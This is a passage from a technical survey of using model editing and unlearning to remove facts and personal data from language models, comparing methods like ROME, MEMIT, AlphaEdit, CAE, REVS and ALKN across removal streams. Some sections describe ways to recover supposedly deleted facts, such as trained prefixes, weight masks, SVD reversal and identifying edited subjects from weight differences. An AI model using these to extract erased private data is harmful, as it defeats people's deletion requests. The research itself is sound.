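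Gradient ascent has no residual that shrinks to zero, so overlapping requests should do more harm than they do when facts are inserted. Xu and colleagues argue that such requests produce aligned gradients, which accumulate and push down the probability of words the requests share, many of which ordinary text needs. Their remedy filters out passages that closely resemble earlier requests, unless leaving a passage out would noticeably change the model's loss on the new request. They added this exception because "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob" look alike but identify different people. In their ablations, removing the filter hurt results less than using one unlearning algorithm for every request. The filter could matter more for a cluster of requests about one person, since the tested requests mixed personal details, copyrighted text and harmful content.

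### Showing that a fact is gone

After editing a model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris, an editor can check the change by asking the model where it is. Removing the location is harder to check because the editor must show that the model no longer contains it. Even if the model stops answering "Seattle" to the original question, that answer may still appear when someone rewords the question, inspects the model's inner layers or trains it a little further.

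Suppression stops the model from stating a fact, while erasure leaves nothing in the weights from which anyone can recover it. A single successful recovery disproves erasure, but failed attempts show only that those methods did not work.

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) raised this problem early for edited models by recovering supposedly deleted answers from the hidden states of intermediate layers and by rewording the question. Ashuach and colleagues later applied stricter tests to private data that models had actually memorised, including 205 email addresses in Llama-3-8B. They counted a string as fully removed only if at least one of its two rarest tokens had dropped out of the model's 100 most probable predictions. They also looked for the tokens in every layer, in the changes between layers, and after inserting random characters into the prompt. A leak in any one layer counted against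 the method.

Since 2025 several groups have tried to undo edits. A locate-then-edit method adds a change to the old matrix, W′ = W + Δ, so isolating Δ, or stopping it from taking effect, can restore the old behaviour. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, isolate Δ with the singular value decomposition. After a single ROME edit in GPT2-XL, the strongest component of the edited matrix nearly matched the update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. When they deleted the top 10 to 15 components, the model's next word matched the one it gave before the edit in 94% of cases for GPT2-XL, 80% for GPT-J and LLaMA3, and 63% for Qwen2.5. They needed neither the original weights nor any information about the edit.

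Single ROME edits probably suit this method best, because one large change stands out. REVIVE, which keeps updates out of the dominant singular directions, might resist it, though this needs testing. A follow-up, *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026), starts from the hypothesis that different edits occupy different entries within the dominant components, so someone could reverse one edit and leave the others in place. If that holds for removals, undoing one deletion would not require undoing them all.

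Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found that one small set of weights helps to maintain many unrelated edits. They trained a mask that sets selected entries of the edited matrices to zero, using 3,000 CounterFact edits made with ROME or MEMIT, and tested it on 1,700 others. In most cases the mask removed 10% or less of an edited matrix. On the unseen edits, the old answer became more probable than the new one in 68% to 82% of cases, compared with at most about 7% before masking. They attribute this to the edited layer writing an abnormally strong signal, which draws the attention of later layers away from the original fact but leaves that fact in the model. Consistent with this, editing success fell from 98% to 38% when they applied the mask during editing.

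Both methods need access to the weights. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) changed only the input. They placed a prefix of 16 vectors in front of every question and trained it on 1,000 edited facts whose old answers they knew. They then tested it on 1,000 others. Across three models and five editors, the prefix restored the original model's top prediction for 80% of the held-out facts. For AlphaEdit alone, the share was between 80% and 85%, so confining updates to a null space gave no visible protection. A plain-text version, which a user could type into a chat window, recovered 49%.

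The prefix seems to work partly by changing the key, since an edit acts on one particular key. In models edited with MEMIT, the prefix reduced the size of the edit's contribution by 64% to 87%. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Baser and colleagues measured a similar reduction for facts that the prefix failed to recover. The prefix also raised the average share of correct answers in unedited models from 36% to 55%, so some of its effect may be a general improvement in recall. They add that a recovered answer does not prove that the original knowledge is intact in any particular internal representation. But the answer can often be recovered, which matters to a person who asked for deletion.

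These experiments inserted facts, but they bear on removal more directly than most of the editing literature because they recovered the old fact, which is what a removal request targets. The results may still not fully apply to removal, for two reasons. The edits gave the model a competing answer, and a refusal might leave a different trace. The facts were also mostly public, so training texts may repeat them many times and the model may store them redundantly. A telephone number that occurred a few times could be easier to erase.

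The possibility of recovery also affects how to judge remedies for collapse. For insertion, a smaller weight change is better as long as the model learns the new answer. For removal, Xu and colleagues describe a trade-off in which too much drift collapses the model and too little leaves the knowledge recoverable. They therefore test for recovery by relearning, in which they fine-tune the unlearned model on retained or unrelated text without the forget set, and by rounding the weights to 4 bits, which can erase a small change along with the forgetting it caused. Size penalties, null-space projections and norm anchors all limit change, so a removal method that uses them could preserve the model's general ability because it has altered very little. Such methods need a recovery test as well as tests of general ability.

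### A memory of past removals

Some of the best remedies for collapse require a record of earlier edits. A history-aware update needs the running sum of kk⊤ over the keys k of those edits, and BetaEdit and EvoEdit also incorporate the keys into their projectors. This record is harmless when the edits are corrections, but when they are deletions, the editor has to keep something computed from the name of every person who asked to be removed, and use it again for each new request.

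Removing a fact from a model can point to what its owner wanted hidden. Sun and colleagues demonstrated a related leak in model editing, where the difference between a model's weights before and after a batch of edits can be used to identify the edited subjects. From a list of candidates that included the right names, they identified 93% or more of the subjects on average, for both MEMIT and AlphaEdit and for batches of 10 to 100 facts. An outsider would need both versions of the weights, which are available when someone publishes an open-weight model and later a corrected version.

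A sum of earlier keys contains the same kind of information without the intervening update, so whoever holds the sum can probably learn at least as much from it. This is an inference from their result. The sum should reveal less as it grows, because thousands of keys eventually cover most directions, and almost any name would then seem to match.

Sun and colleagues also tested a defence that mixes the keys of unrelated decoy subjects into the update. At moderate strength, the true subjects were much harder to identify, and the edits still succeeded at least 96% of the time. At the highest strength, AlphaEdit's success rate fell to 46%. The defence disguises the weight change, so it would not protect a separately stored sum.

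Xu and colleagues propose a filter that keeps a more explicit trace of the forgotten data. It compares each new passage with all earlier forget sets, so the operator must store the text of past requests or at least its embeddings (vectors that represent its meaning). To delete a person's data from the model, the operator therefore has to keep a copy or close derivative of that data outside the model.

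Whether a duty to delete permits such records is both a legal and a technical question. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, information is personal data if it relates to a person who can be identified from it, directly or indirectly. A sum of keys contains no readable names, but the fingerprint result makes it risky to assume that the sum is anonymous. Operators who want to avoid the question could discard the record after each request, but they would lose the history term's protection against drift. They could also collect requests into larger batches, since a batch solve needs no history within the batch. That would shorten the record but delay each person's deletion.

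## Editing methods used to remove knowledge

Several groups have used editors to remove knowledge, but they removed at most a few hundred facts from any one model, far fewer than in the long insertion runs. Their results therefore mainly show whether an editor can stop a model from giving an answer, and what else the model loses.

### A refusal as the new answer

Li and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They turned each removal request into an edit by replacing the true answers in the forget set with refusals, and left the editor's algorithm unchanged.

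The study compared five editors with four unlearning methods. The editors were ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, and two that keep their changes in a side memory, GRACE and WISE. The unlearning methods were gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL minimisation (gradient ascent with a penalty for departing from the original predictions on the retain set) and one the study calls DPO. Its formula for DPO is ordinary training on refusals and on the retain set, without the pairs of preferred and rejected answers that normally define the method. The study did not include NPO, so the unlearning baselines were fairly weak.

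The experiments covered two kinds of knowledge. For facts the model learned in its original training, they used the 217 questions about real authors and the world that come with TOFU. For fine-tuned knowledge, they used PISTOL, a set of 400 questions about invented sales and employment contracts, on which the model was first fine-tuned. They removed 40 of the original facts or 20 of the fine-tuned ones and tested retention on the remaining questions. The score is ROUGE-1 recall, the share of the words in the true answer that also appear in the model's answer. Before any removal, Llama2-7B scored 0.82 on the real facts and 1.00 on the contracts.

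| Method | Real facts: forget (lower is better) | Real facts: retain | Contracts: forget (lower is better) | Contracts: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| KL minimisation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| DPO | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
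| GRACE | 0.65 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

ROME and MEMIT wrecked the model within 40 removals, and most of the damage came in the first 20, after which the retained score was 0.27 with ROME and 0.21 with MEMIT. GRACE preserved everything it was meant to keep but removed little of the target knowledge, and nothing from the contracts. AlphaEdit and WISE gave the best balance between removal and retention on real facts. AlphaEdit's removals also held up best when GPT-4 rephrased the 40 questions. Its forget score rose only from 0.08 to 0.14, compared with 0.28 to 0.46 for WISE and 0.30 to 0.42 for gradient difference.

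Li and colleagues compare the methods with a single score, which is 1 minus the forget score plus the retain score. A perfect score is 2, and a model that has forgotten nothing or everything scores about 1. On the real facts, AlphaEdit scored 1.606, WISE 1.481 and gradient difference 1.321. The realistic maximum is about 1.82, because the original model's answers contained only 82% of the right words.

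That ranking depends on the model. On Mistral-7B, the same calculation gives gradient difference 1.52, AlphaEdit 1.40 and WISE 1.08. On Llama3.1-8B, AlphaEdit scored highest, at 1.33, but its forget score was 0.52, so about half the words of the answers it was meant to delete remained. Gradient difference hardly changed Llama3.1-8B. Li and colleagues took its learning rate from the PISTOL paper, so other settings might have worked better. Gradient difference also trains on the retain set, which the editing methods don't use, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this could give it an unfair advantage.

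### Why the contracts fared worse

After 20 removals with AlphaEdit, Llama2-7B scored only 0.25 on the remaining contracts, and after 40 it scored 0.01. It still scored 0.73 on real-world facts after 40 removals. This may be because AlphaEdit protects the directions used by a sample of Wikipedia text, and the invented contracts are not in Wikipedia. If so, an operator removing data the model was recently fine-tuned on would have to add keys from that data to the protected sample.

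The projector cannot be the whole explanation, however, because DPO has no projector and gave the same result after 40 removals, scoring 0.01 on the other contracts and 0.73 on real facts. Questions about contracts of the same two types are probably so similar that a change aimed at one contract affects the rest. On Mistral-7B, AlphaEdit also damaged the world facts, where the score fell to 0.02.

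The rapid failure of ROME and MEMIT also does not show how much harm comes from removal itself, because the experiment differed in several ways from the one in which MEMIT lasted for about 1,400 single insertions on GPT-J. Li and colleagues used a different model, and their targets were refusals instead of short new answers. To save computation, they also estimated the key statistics for MEMIT and AlphaEdit from 1,000 text samples, a hundredth of the number that Meng and colleagues used. A poor estimate could have left much of the old knowledge unprotected, but it cannot explain the failure of ROME, for which they kept the default number.

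### One edit for several questions

*Editing as Unlearning* also offers a remedy that works only for removal, because one refusal can answer many questions, while each inserted fact needs its own target, such as the city a landmark is in. Li and colleagues join several questions into a single prompt and edit the model once so that this prompt leads to "I don't know", a method they call query merging. The table gives their results for 80 facts on Llama2-7B. The first row is the ordinary method, with one edit per question.

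| Questions per edit | Edits | ROME: forget | ROME: retain | MEMIT: forget | MEMIT: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.011 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.018 | 0.418 | 0.073 | 0.705 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.045 | 0.667 | 0.054 | 0.700 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.139 | 0.678 | 0.308 | 0.789 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.612 | 0.791 | 0.587 | 0.827 |

Making few edits keeps the model intact, but the model forgets less as each joined prompt gets longer. Groups of five gave the best compromise. On the two-point scale, Li and colleagues report 1.622 for ROME and 1.632 for MEMIT, close to AlphaEdit's 1.636 without merging and above gradient difference's 1.596. (The table's figures work out to 1.646 for MEMIT in groups of five, and 1.632 is its score in groups of four.) The removal also held when they reworded the questions, with forget scores of 0.033 for ROME and 0.041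 for MEMIT.

Merging probably helps because it makes fewer changes to the weights, since 40 merged edits destroyed the model just as 80 separate ones did. If so, merging delays the collapse without preventing it. A thousand requests in groups of five would still require 200 edits, five times the number that destroyed the model under ROME and MEMIT. Merging would also delay some deletions, as larger batches do.

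This dataset is too small to show whether AlphaEdit would collapse after a thousand removals. It has only 217 questions about real facts, so removing 100 leaves 117 for checking what the model still knows. AlphaEdit's retained score showed no downward trend over the range tested (0.74 after 20 removals, 0.69 after 40 and 0.75 after 80), but other groups found that it collapsed when inserting facts only after thousands of edits.

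### Choosing what the model says instead

A model may give poor answers after an edit to remove knowledge. After AlphaEdit, some of Llama2-7B's answers consisted of stray tokens such as times of day, and after gradient difference some were off-topic. Li and colleagues tried to improve the answers by having the model write its own refusal for each question before the edit. They asked for refusals that mention the subject of the question and gave three examples, including an apology for not knowing the capital of Singapore. Twenty people rated the answers for trustworthiness and for how well they fitted the question. The tailored refusals improved the fit with both WISE and AlphaEdit. They also made AlphaEdit's answers more trustworthy and WISE's slightly less so, although WISE's remained the most trustworthy overall.

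The scores for 20 removals show no evidence that tailored refusals also reduce drift. With them, the retained score fell from 0.74 to 0.70 for AlphaEdit, from 0.27 to 0.21 for ROME, and from 0.21 to 0.05 for MEMIT. Forgetting improved with AlphaEdit on reworded questions, where the score dropped from 0.21 to 0.10, but worsened with WISE on the original questions, where the score rose from 0.26 to 0.46.

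An MIT thesis, Hossain (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, concentrated on the choice of target. Hossain and Kagal (2025), in a workshop paper of the same title, give the numbers. They used TOFU and edited a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on every question in its 10% forget set, which means 400 questions about 20 invented authors. They tried three kinds of target:

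- The single word "dummy", which Patil, Hase and Bansal had found to work better with ROME than "I don't know".
- A wrong answer in the same form as the right one, such as a false title for an author's book. TOFU already contains such answers.
- An "avoidant" answer, written by GPT-4, which admits to having no information and moves on to a related topic. Asked about an invented author's popular book, for example, the model would mention *Pride and Prejudice* instead.

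The experiments combined each target with ROME, WISE and IKE. IKE leaves the weights unchanged and puts examples of the desired behaviour before the user's question. The benchmark is a model trained without the data on the 20 authors, and its model utility was 0.614.

| Method and target | Model utility | Forget quality (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, "dummy" | 0.153 | 0.121 |
| IKE, wrong answer | 0.473 | 0.249 |
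| WISE, wrong answer | 0.603 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Gradient difference | 0.589 | 1 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| Refusal training with a retain loss | 0.538 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

Only ROME with "dummy" and IKE with wrong answers passed the usual threshold of 0.05 for forget quality, and none of the unlearning methods did. But ROME with "dummy" also damaged knowledge the model should have kept. Its ROUGE score on the 180 authors to be retained was 0.09, against 0.98 for the benchmark model, and on real-world facts it was 0.63 against 0.90. With wrong or avoidant answers as targets, the model edited by ROME produced no output for many questions, and changing the settings did not help.

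The 400 edits towards one short word did less harm than the 400 edits towards varied sentences. This fits the derivation, in which repeated removals add little drift when they share a subject and a refusal, as the 20 questions about each author did here. Target length is an equally good explanation, since a one-word target may need a smaller change than a whole sentence.

IKE's result is less useful than it looks, because IKE removes no knowledge from the model. Hossain and Kagal note that this limits IKE where users can reach the model's hidden knowledge. WISE's high utility is also misleading, because the version they used did not apply its edits when the model generated text, so its ROUGE scores were those of the unedited model. WISE did change generated answers in *Editing as Unlearning*, so the fault probably lay in Hossain and Kagal's implementation.

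Their benchmark also shows a problem with scores that reward the lowest possible overlap with the true answer. The model trained without the 20 authors still scored 0.41 on ROUGE for questions about them, presumably because a plausible guess repeats words from the question. The model edited with ROME scored 0.04. By this measure, it was less similar to the model trained without the authors than its forget quality suggests.

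### Removing everything about one person

A person who asks a company to forget them wants every fact gone, including facts that nobody thought to list. Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, argue that existing editors handle this badly because they treat each question separately. The changes computed for different questions about the same person can conflict, so some facts survive. Their method, CAE, has four steps:

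1. It collects facts about the person from Wikidata, a public database, turns them into prompts and paraphrases them.
2. It computes the key of each prompt at the last token of the person's name. A singular value decomposition then picks out the prompts whose keys best cover the main directions of the whole set. About 70 prompts per person were enough.
3. For each prompt, it searches for the change δ to the hidden state that makes the model say it does not know. A penalty keeps the results close together.
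4. It writes the changes into several layers with MEMIT's formula.

The third step is the new one. For the j-th prompt x_j, with hidden state h_j and refusal o, CAE minimises

$$L_j=-\log\Pr(o\mid x_j;\,h_j+\delta_j)+\lambda_c\Big\|(h_j+\delta_j)-\frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{k<j}(h_k+\delta_k)\Big\|^2$$

The first term rewards a refusal. The second, with weight λ_c = 0.05, grows as the new hidden state gets farther from the average of the earlier ones, so all questions about Jackie Chan, for instance, should lead to nearly the same state.

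Han and colleagues removed knowledge of 100 real people in the RWKU benchmark, using a fresh copy of the model for each person. The table gives scores for Llama3-8B-Instruct on questions about the removed person, questions about closely related facts, and MMLU.

| Method | Removed person (lower is better) | Related facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 79.6 | 90.7 | 65.7 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 | 64.8 |
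| MEMIT | 26.6 | 76.4 | 66.0 |
| EMMET | 29.0 | 79.9 | 65.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 58.1 | 84.1 | 65.6 |
| CAE | 15.9 | 72.2 | 65.4 |

CAE removed the most knowledge, and its advantage was largest on harder questions. On multiple-choice questions about people it had supposedly forgotten, the model edited with MEMIT was right 82% of the time, up from 76% before editing, so it could still recognise answers that it no longer gave unprompted. The model edited with CAE was right 30% of the time. But CAE also lost more related facts than any other editor in the table, and its average score for forgetting and retention was only about three points higher than those of EMMET and MEMIT.

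The consistency penalty may also matter less than the name suggests. When Han and colleagues varied its weight from 0.01 to 0.2, the scores hardly changed. They did not test a weight of zero, so their results cannot separate the gain due to the penalty from the gain due to the choice of prompts.

AlphaEdit, the best editor in the Llama2-7B comparison, removed little here, and it was also weak on Llama3.1-8B in *Editing as Unlearning*. Its projector may be the cause. Wikipedia covers famous people thoroughly, so much of a famous person's key may lie in the directions the projector protects, which leaves little room for the edit. If so, AlphaEdit would preserve knowledge partly because its edits delete little.

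For TOFU, the group removed knowledge of 20 invented authors, each from a separate copy of a fine-tuned Llama2-7B. CAE lowered the average probability of the true answers from 0.99 to 0.15, compared with 0.39 for AlphaEdit and 0.41 for MEMIT. Model utility was 0.63 for all three, almost the same as before editing. But removing only one author from each copy can hardly reveal cumulative damage.

In a small experiment, Han and colleagues removed knowledge of five people from one model, one after another. They stress that the model did not regain what it had forgotten about the earlier people. However, its knowledge scores fell for people not yet removed. Removing Bruce Lee lowered the score for Jackie Chan from 0.79 to 0.57, which is understandable because both are martial-arts actors. Removing Jackie Chan next lowered the score for Warren, the fourth person on the list, from 0.76 to 0.26.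 The score for the fifth person, Christina, fell only from 0.73 to 0.67 over four removals.

This looks like the spread of refusals to other subjects that is expected when updates share a target, although one run with five people cannot confirm it. A penalty that draws every question about a person towards one state might make the spread worse, because it strengthens the part that all the updates share. Han and colleagues call batch and sequential removal an open challenge.

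### Lowering the rank of a private string

REVS, by Ashuach and colleagues, lowers the scores of a private string's tokens in selected columns of the feed-forward matrix. The model then continues with whatever it ranks next, often a plausible but different email address or a generic placeholder, rather than a shared refusal.

REVS first finds the layers where the token to be removed already ranks high among the model's candidate next words. In Llama-3-8B, it considers the 1,000 columns in each of these layers that respond most strongly to the prompt and edits those most closely tied to the token, at most 45 per layer for an email address. It converts columns into vocabulary scores with the model's output matrix. This matrix has no exact inverse, so converting an edited column back is only approximate, and REVS repeats the adjustment until the token falls to the intended rank.

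The test data included the 205 memorised email addresses, 203 web addresses that Llama-3-8B had also memorised in training, and 200 invented social security numbers that the researchers taught it. They removed 50 addresses or 100 numbers at a time and repeated each experiment with six random splits. Efficacy rises as a string's rare tokens rank lower in the model's predictions. Specificity is the share of the other memorised strings that the model still reproduces exactly.

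| Data and method | Efficacy | Specificity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social security numbers, REVS | 98.9% | 82.2% | 60.9% |
| Social security numbers, MEMIT | 30.7% | 22.7% | 61.0% |
| Email addresses, REVS | 59.7% | 65.7% | 61.8% |
| Email addresses, MEMIT | 63.6% | 24.8% | 62.2% |
| Web addresses, REVS | 78.2% | 30.9% | 62.3% |
| Web addresses, MEMIT | 34.4% | 12.0% | 62.1% |

For this test, Ashuach and colleagues changed MEMIT's objective so that it lowered the probability of the private tokens. REVS was better at removing the strings and at preserving the rest of the model's knowledge, except that MEMIT was slightly better at removing email addresses. REVS also resisted attempts to recover the strings from inside the model about as well as the best alternative on email addresses, and clearly better on the other two datasets.

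The losses are still large. After 50 removals with REVS, a model could no longer reproduce a third of the email addresses and more than two thirds of the web addresses it was meant to keep. Its MMLU score stayed within half a point of the original, so someone checking only MMLU would have missed these losses.

The invented numbers were much easier to remove than the strings the model had learned in its original training. This is a reason for caution about TOFU and PISTOL, where the facts to be removed also come from recent fine-tuning. As the number of targets increased, the combined score of REVS stayed steady for the social security numbers but fell for the email and web addresses. Ashuach and colleagues suggest, based on their GPT-J results, that retuning the settings for larger numbers of edits would raise the scores. They name removal at larger scale as the first area that needs further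 work.

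## Collapse in a stream of removal requests

Five removals in a row will usually harm a model more than one, because every removal does some damage. The damage compounds only if the fifth removal does more harm than it would have done on its own. To separate the two cases in editing, Gupta and colleagues took the fact whose insertion had broken one model and wrote it into a fresh copy. Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the equivalent test for removal in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*.

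### The same request on a fresh model

The researchers divided 20 of TOFU's invented authors into five requests and removed them one after another, using NPO with a retain loss. They also removed each request separately from a fresh copy of the original model. A model that forgets more usually loses more utility, so they tuned the learning rates until both versions had similar ROUGE scores on the forgotten answers. Removing a request reduced utility more in the sequence than on a fresh copy, and the reduction grew as the sequence went on.

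They then compared the sequence with a single run that removed everything requested so far. Utility fell mildly in the single run and drastically in the sequence, again at equal forgetting. This matches editing, where GPT-J withstood one large MEMIT batch but not a long sequence of single edits.

A single large removal can also make a model collapse. In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) removed TOFU authors in a single request and measured model utility before and after. With DPO and a retain loss, utility stayed at 0.76 when the request covered two authors but fell to zero when it covered ten. With refusal training and a retain loss, the corresponding scores were 0.67 and zero. A study of repeated removal therefore has to control the size of each request as well as the number of requests.

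Wuerkaixi and colleagues distinguish two sources of damage in a stream. Accumulative decline is the sum of the damage each request does on its own. Cascading degradation is the extra damage done when earlier removals have already weakened the answers that a later request targets. Applying the usual strength again then removes more than necessary and harms the rest of the model. Consistent with this account, they found that the answers targeted by each later request had already lost a substantial part of their original probability by the time it arrived, yet these requests did more damage.

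A simple classifier shows how gradient ascent can overshoot in this way. If the classifier assigns probability π to the correct label of an example x, each step changes the weights in proportion to (1 − π)x. The factor 1 − π is 0.1 for an answer with a probability of 0.9 and 0.5 for one that earlier removals have lowered to 0.5, so the same settings change the weights five times as much. For this classifier, Wuerkaixi and colleagues prove that when two requests contain similar examples with the same labels, the later one changes the parameters more than it would alone. The gap grows with the number of training steps. The proof does not establish how much utility the model loses.

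NPO should be less prone to collapse, because its updates weaken as an answer's probability falls relative to a reference model. But if the operator uses the latest model as the reference for each new request, NPO treats an answer already reduced to half its original probability as untouched and starts again at full strength. Keeping the original model as the reference would avoid this, but the comparison did not include that choice.

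If overlap between requests drives the cascade, unrelated requests should do less harm. Wuerkaixi and colleagues alternated news articles with text from the Harry Potter books. Utility fell less when a Harry Potter request followed a news request than when one Harry Potter book followed another, but with the competing methods, utility fell sharply when the next news request arrived.

### Adjusting the strength of each removal

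Their remedy, ALKN (Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation), avoids gradient ascent. It first fine-tunes the model on the forget set, so that the model knows this data better, and then subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change:

$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\lambda\,(\theta_{ft}-\theta_{t-1})$$

Here θ_{t−1} and θ_t are the weights before and after request t, θ_ft are the fine-tuned weights, and λ is 0.8. Ordinary fine-tuning converges because its loss, unlike that of gradient ascent, has a lower bound.

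ALKN adapts the fine-tuning to a stream in three ways. It multiplies each token's loss by σ(10(π − 1)), where σ is the logistic function and π is the token's probability before the request. This factor is 0.5 for a token with a probability of 1, 0.27 at a probability of 0.9, and 0.007 at 0.5, so answers that earlier removals have half erased contribute little to the loss. ALKN also confines each request to a subset of the parameters, which shrinks to 30% by the end of training and tends to exclude those that earlier requests changed most. Finally, it uses a lower learning rate for any of these heavily changed parameters that remain in the subset.

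The table gives model utility after each of five TOFU requests. The last two rows come from Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026). *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* compares ALKN with COP, a new method that projects each update away from directions that earlier requests used. The two research groups calculate utility slightly differently, so only the trends are comparable.

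| Tested by | Method and model | Before | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuerkaixi and colleagues | NPO with retain loss, Phi-1.5 | 0.524 | 0.482 | 0.447 | 0.381 | 0.309 | 0.184 |
| Wuerkaixi and colleagues | ALKN, Phi-1.5 | 0.524 | 0.513 | 0.485 | 0.463 | 0.458 | 0.453 |
| Belieni and colleagues | ALKN, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.599 | 0.534 | 0.338 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Belieni and colleagues | ALKN, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.667 | 0.436 | 0.084 | 0.042 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

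In tests by Wuerkaixi and colleagues, NPO lost 0.04 in utility with the first request and 0.12 with the last, even though they halved its learning rate after every request. ALKN lost 0.07 in total and forgot the last request about as thoroughly as NPO did. Without the token factor, ALKN removed more than necessary and its final utility was 0.335, which supports the idea that overshooting causes part of the damage.

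ALKN did less well on long texts. After ALKN removed three Harry Potter books from Llama-2-7B, the model kept about 73% of its score on a general sentence-completion test. That is well below the 95% claimed in the paper's introduction, but with NPO and a retain loss, the score on the same test fell to zero.

When Belieni and colleagues tested ALKN, it collapsed within three requests, each covering two authors instead of the original four. They tried twelve combinations of learning rate, training length and learning-rate decay, including settings close to the published ones. The way they chose among the twelve may have exaggerated the failure. They took the run with the highest harmonic mean of utility and forget quality, which is a p-value and often tiny. A collapsed model with a utility of 0.004 can score up to 0.008 on this measure. A healthy model with a utility of 0.5 scores less than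 that whenever its p-value is below 0.004, so the rule could have passed over a better run.

The selection rule cannot explain their results on RWKU, where the model had to forget real people, because there they chose settings by a score that combined utility with a direct measure of memorisation. ALKN lowered the utility of Llama-3.2-3B from 0.497 to 0.070 after the first request, and utility never rose above 0.162 afterwards. On that combined score, the chosen ALKN run gets about 0.25 and the original model about 0.40, so none of the twelve settings did better than leaving the model untouched. They ran each setting with only one random seed.

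Xu and colleagues ran ALKN through 300 requests on Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and it did not collapse. Their models were larger and their requests much smaller than those of Belieni and colleagues, and either difference could have affected the result. Both groups were promoting methods that compete with ALKN, so a general bias against it cannot explain why their results differ.

### Different shapes of decline

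Xu and colleagues built their mixed stream of requests from synthetic text and measured the results every 60 requests. Their retained-utility score is 1 when the model matches one trained only on the data to be kept. The table gives this score for some of the methods. FIT is the group's own method.

| Model | Method | 60 | 120 | 180 | 240 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
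| Llama-3-8B | Gradient difference | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | NPO | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3-8B | ALKN | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3-8B | FIT with one algorithm | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3-8B | FIT | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-14B | Gradient ascent | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-14B | NPO | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
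| Qwen3-14B | ALKN | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-14B | FIT | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Gradient ascent on Qwen3-14B comes closest to the collapse that repeated editing causes, with a partial loss followed by total failure. Under the same method, Llama-3-8B had failed before the first measurement. NPO on Qwen3-14B showed the opposite pattern to MEMIT, with losses that shrank from one interval to the next, as one would expect from an objective whose pressure fades. Under gradient difference, Llama-3-8B was severely damaged at first and then partly recovered, probably because training continued on the retained data. Locate-then-edit methods lack this training and so have no comparable way to repair a model.

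A model can also have low retained utility without collapsing, if collapse means losing general abilities. After 300 requests with NPO, Llama-3-8B scored 0.09 on retained utility but 58% on MMLU, compared with 66% for the reference model. With gradient ascent, it scored 24% on MMLU, about what guessing would give, and solved none of the school mathematics problems in another test. With PISCES, which removes knowledge by editing a small part of the weights, it scored 26% on MMLU, and its retained utility was zero from the first measurement.

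FIT avoids collapse mainly by varying the removal algorithm. For each request, it measures how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the input embeddings. If the response is weak, FIT trains the model towards random labels, which is an aggressive method. If the response is medium, it uses NPO. If the response is strong, it uses NPO with a penalty for departing from the original predictions. The version that used one algorithm throughout started almost as well but fell to 0.10 by the 180th request.

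This rule seems to contradict ALKN's. Xu and colleagues take a strong response as a sign that the model has memorised the data and treat that data gently, whereas ALKN is gentle with data that the model has half forgotten. The two rules may agree in practice, because the gradient of the loss tends to be large when the model gives an answer a low probability, so FIT's score could also pick out half-forgotten data. Comparing the score with answer probabilities over a stream of requests would show whether it does.

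Even FIT did some damage that a single general test would miss. After 300 requests, Qwen3-14B scored within a point of the reference model on MMLU, but it scored 74% on school mathematics, compared with 85% for the reference model.

Other curves are harder to compare because the runs differ in how much they forget. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, ran four requests in a row on the news articles in MUSE. With SimNPO, a version of NPO without a reference model, the model's score for retained knowledge fell by 37.1%. On the same dataset, Wuerkaixi and colleagues had found that gradient ascent and NPO, each with a retain loss, brought utility to zero by the third or fourth request.

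Tang and Khanna then added a loss term that pulls the internal representations of forgotten texts towards those of their own paraphrases and pushes them away from those of retained texts. This is meant to reduce the harm from each removal by stopping the two kinds of text from sharing features. With this term, retained knowledge fell by only 3.0% over the four requests. But forgetting also became weaker from one request to the next, so the smaller loss may be partly due to removing less. In their tests of a single request, the modified method also started from a lower point, with a retained score of 0.42 compared with 0.48 for plain SimNPO. Comparing the two methods at equal levels of forgetting would show how much of the benefit remains.

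### How long the streams are

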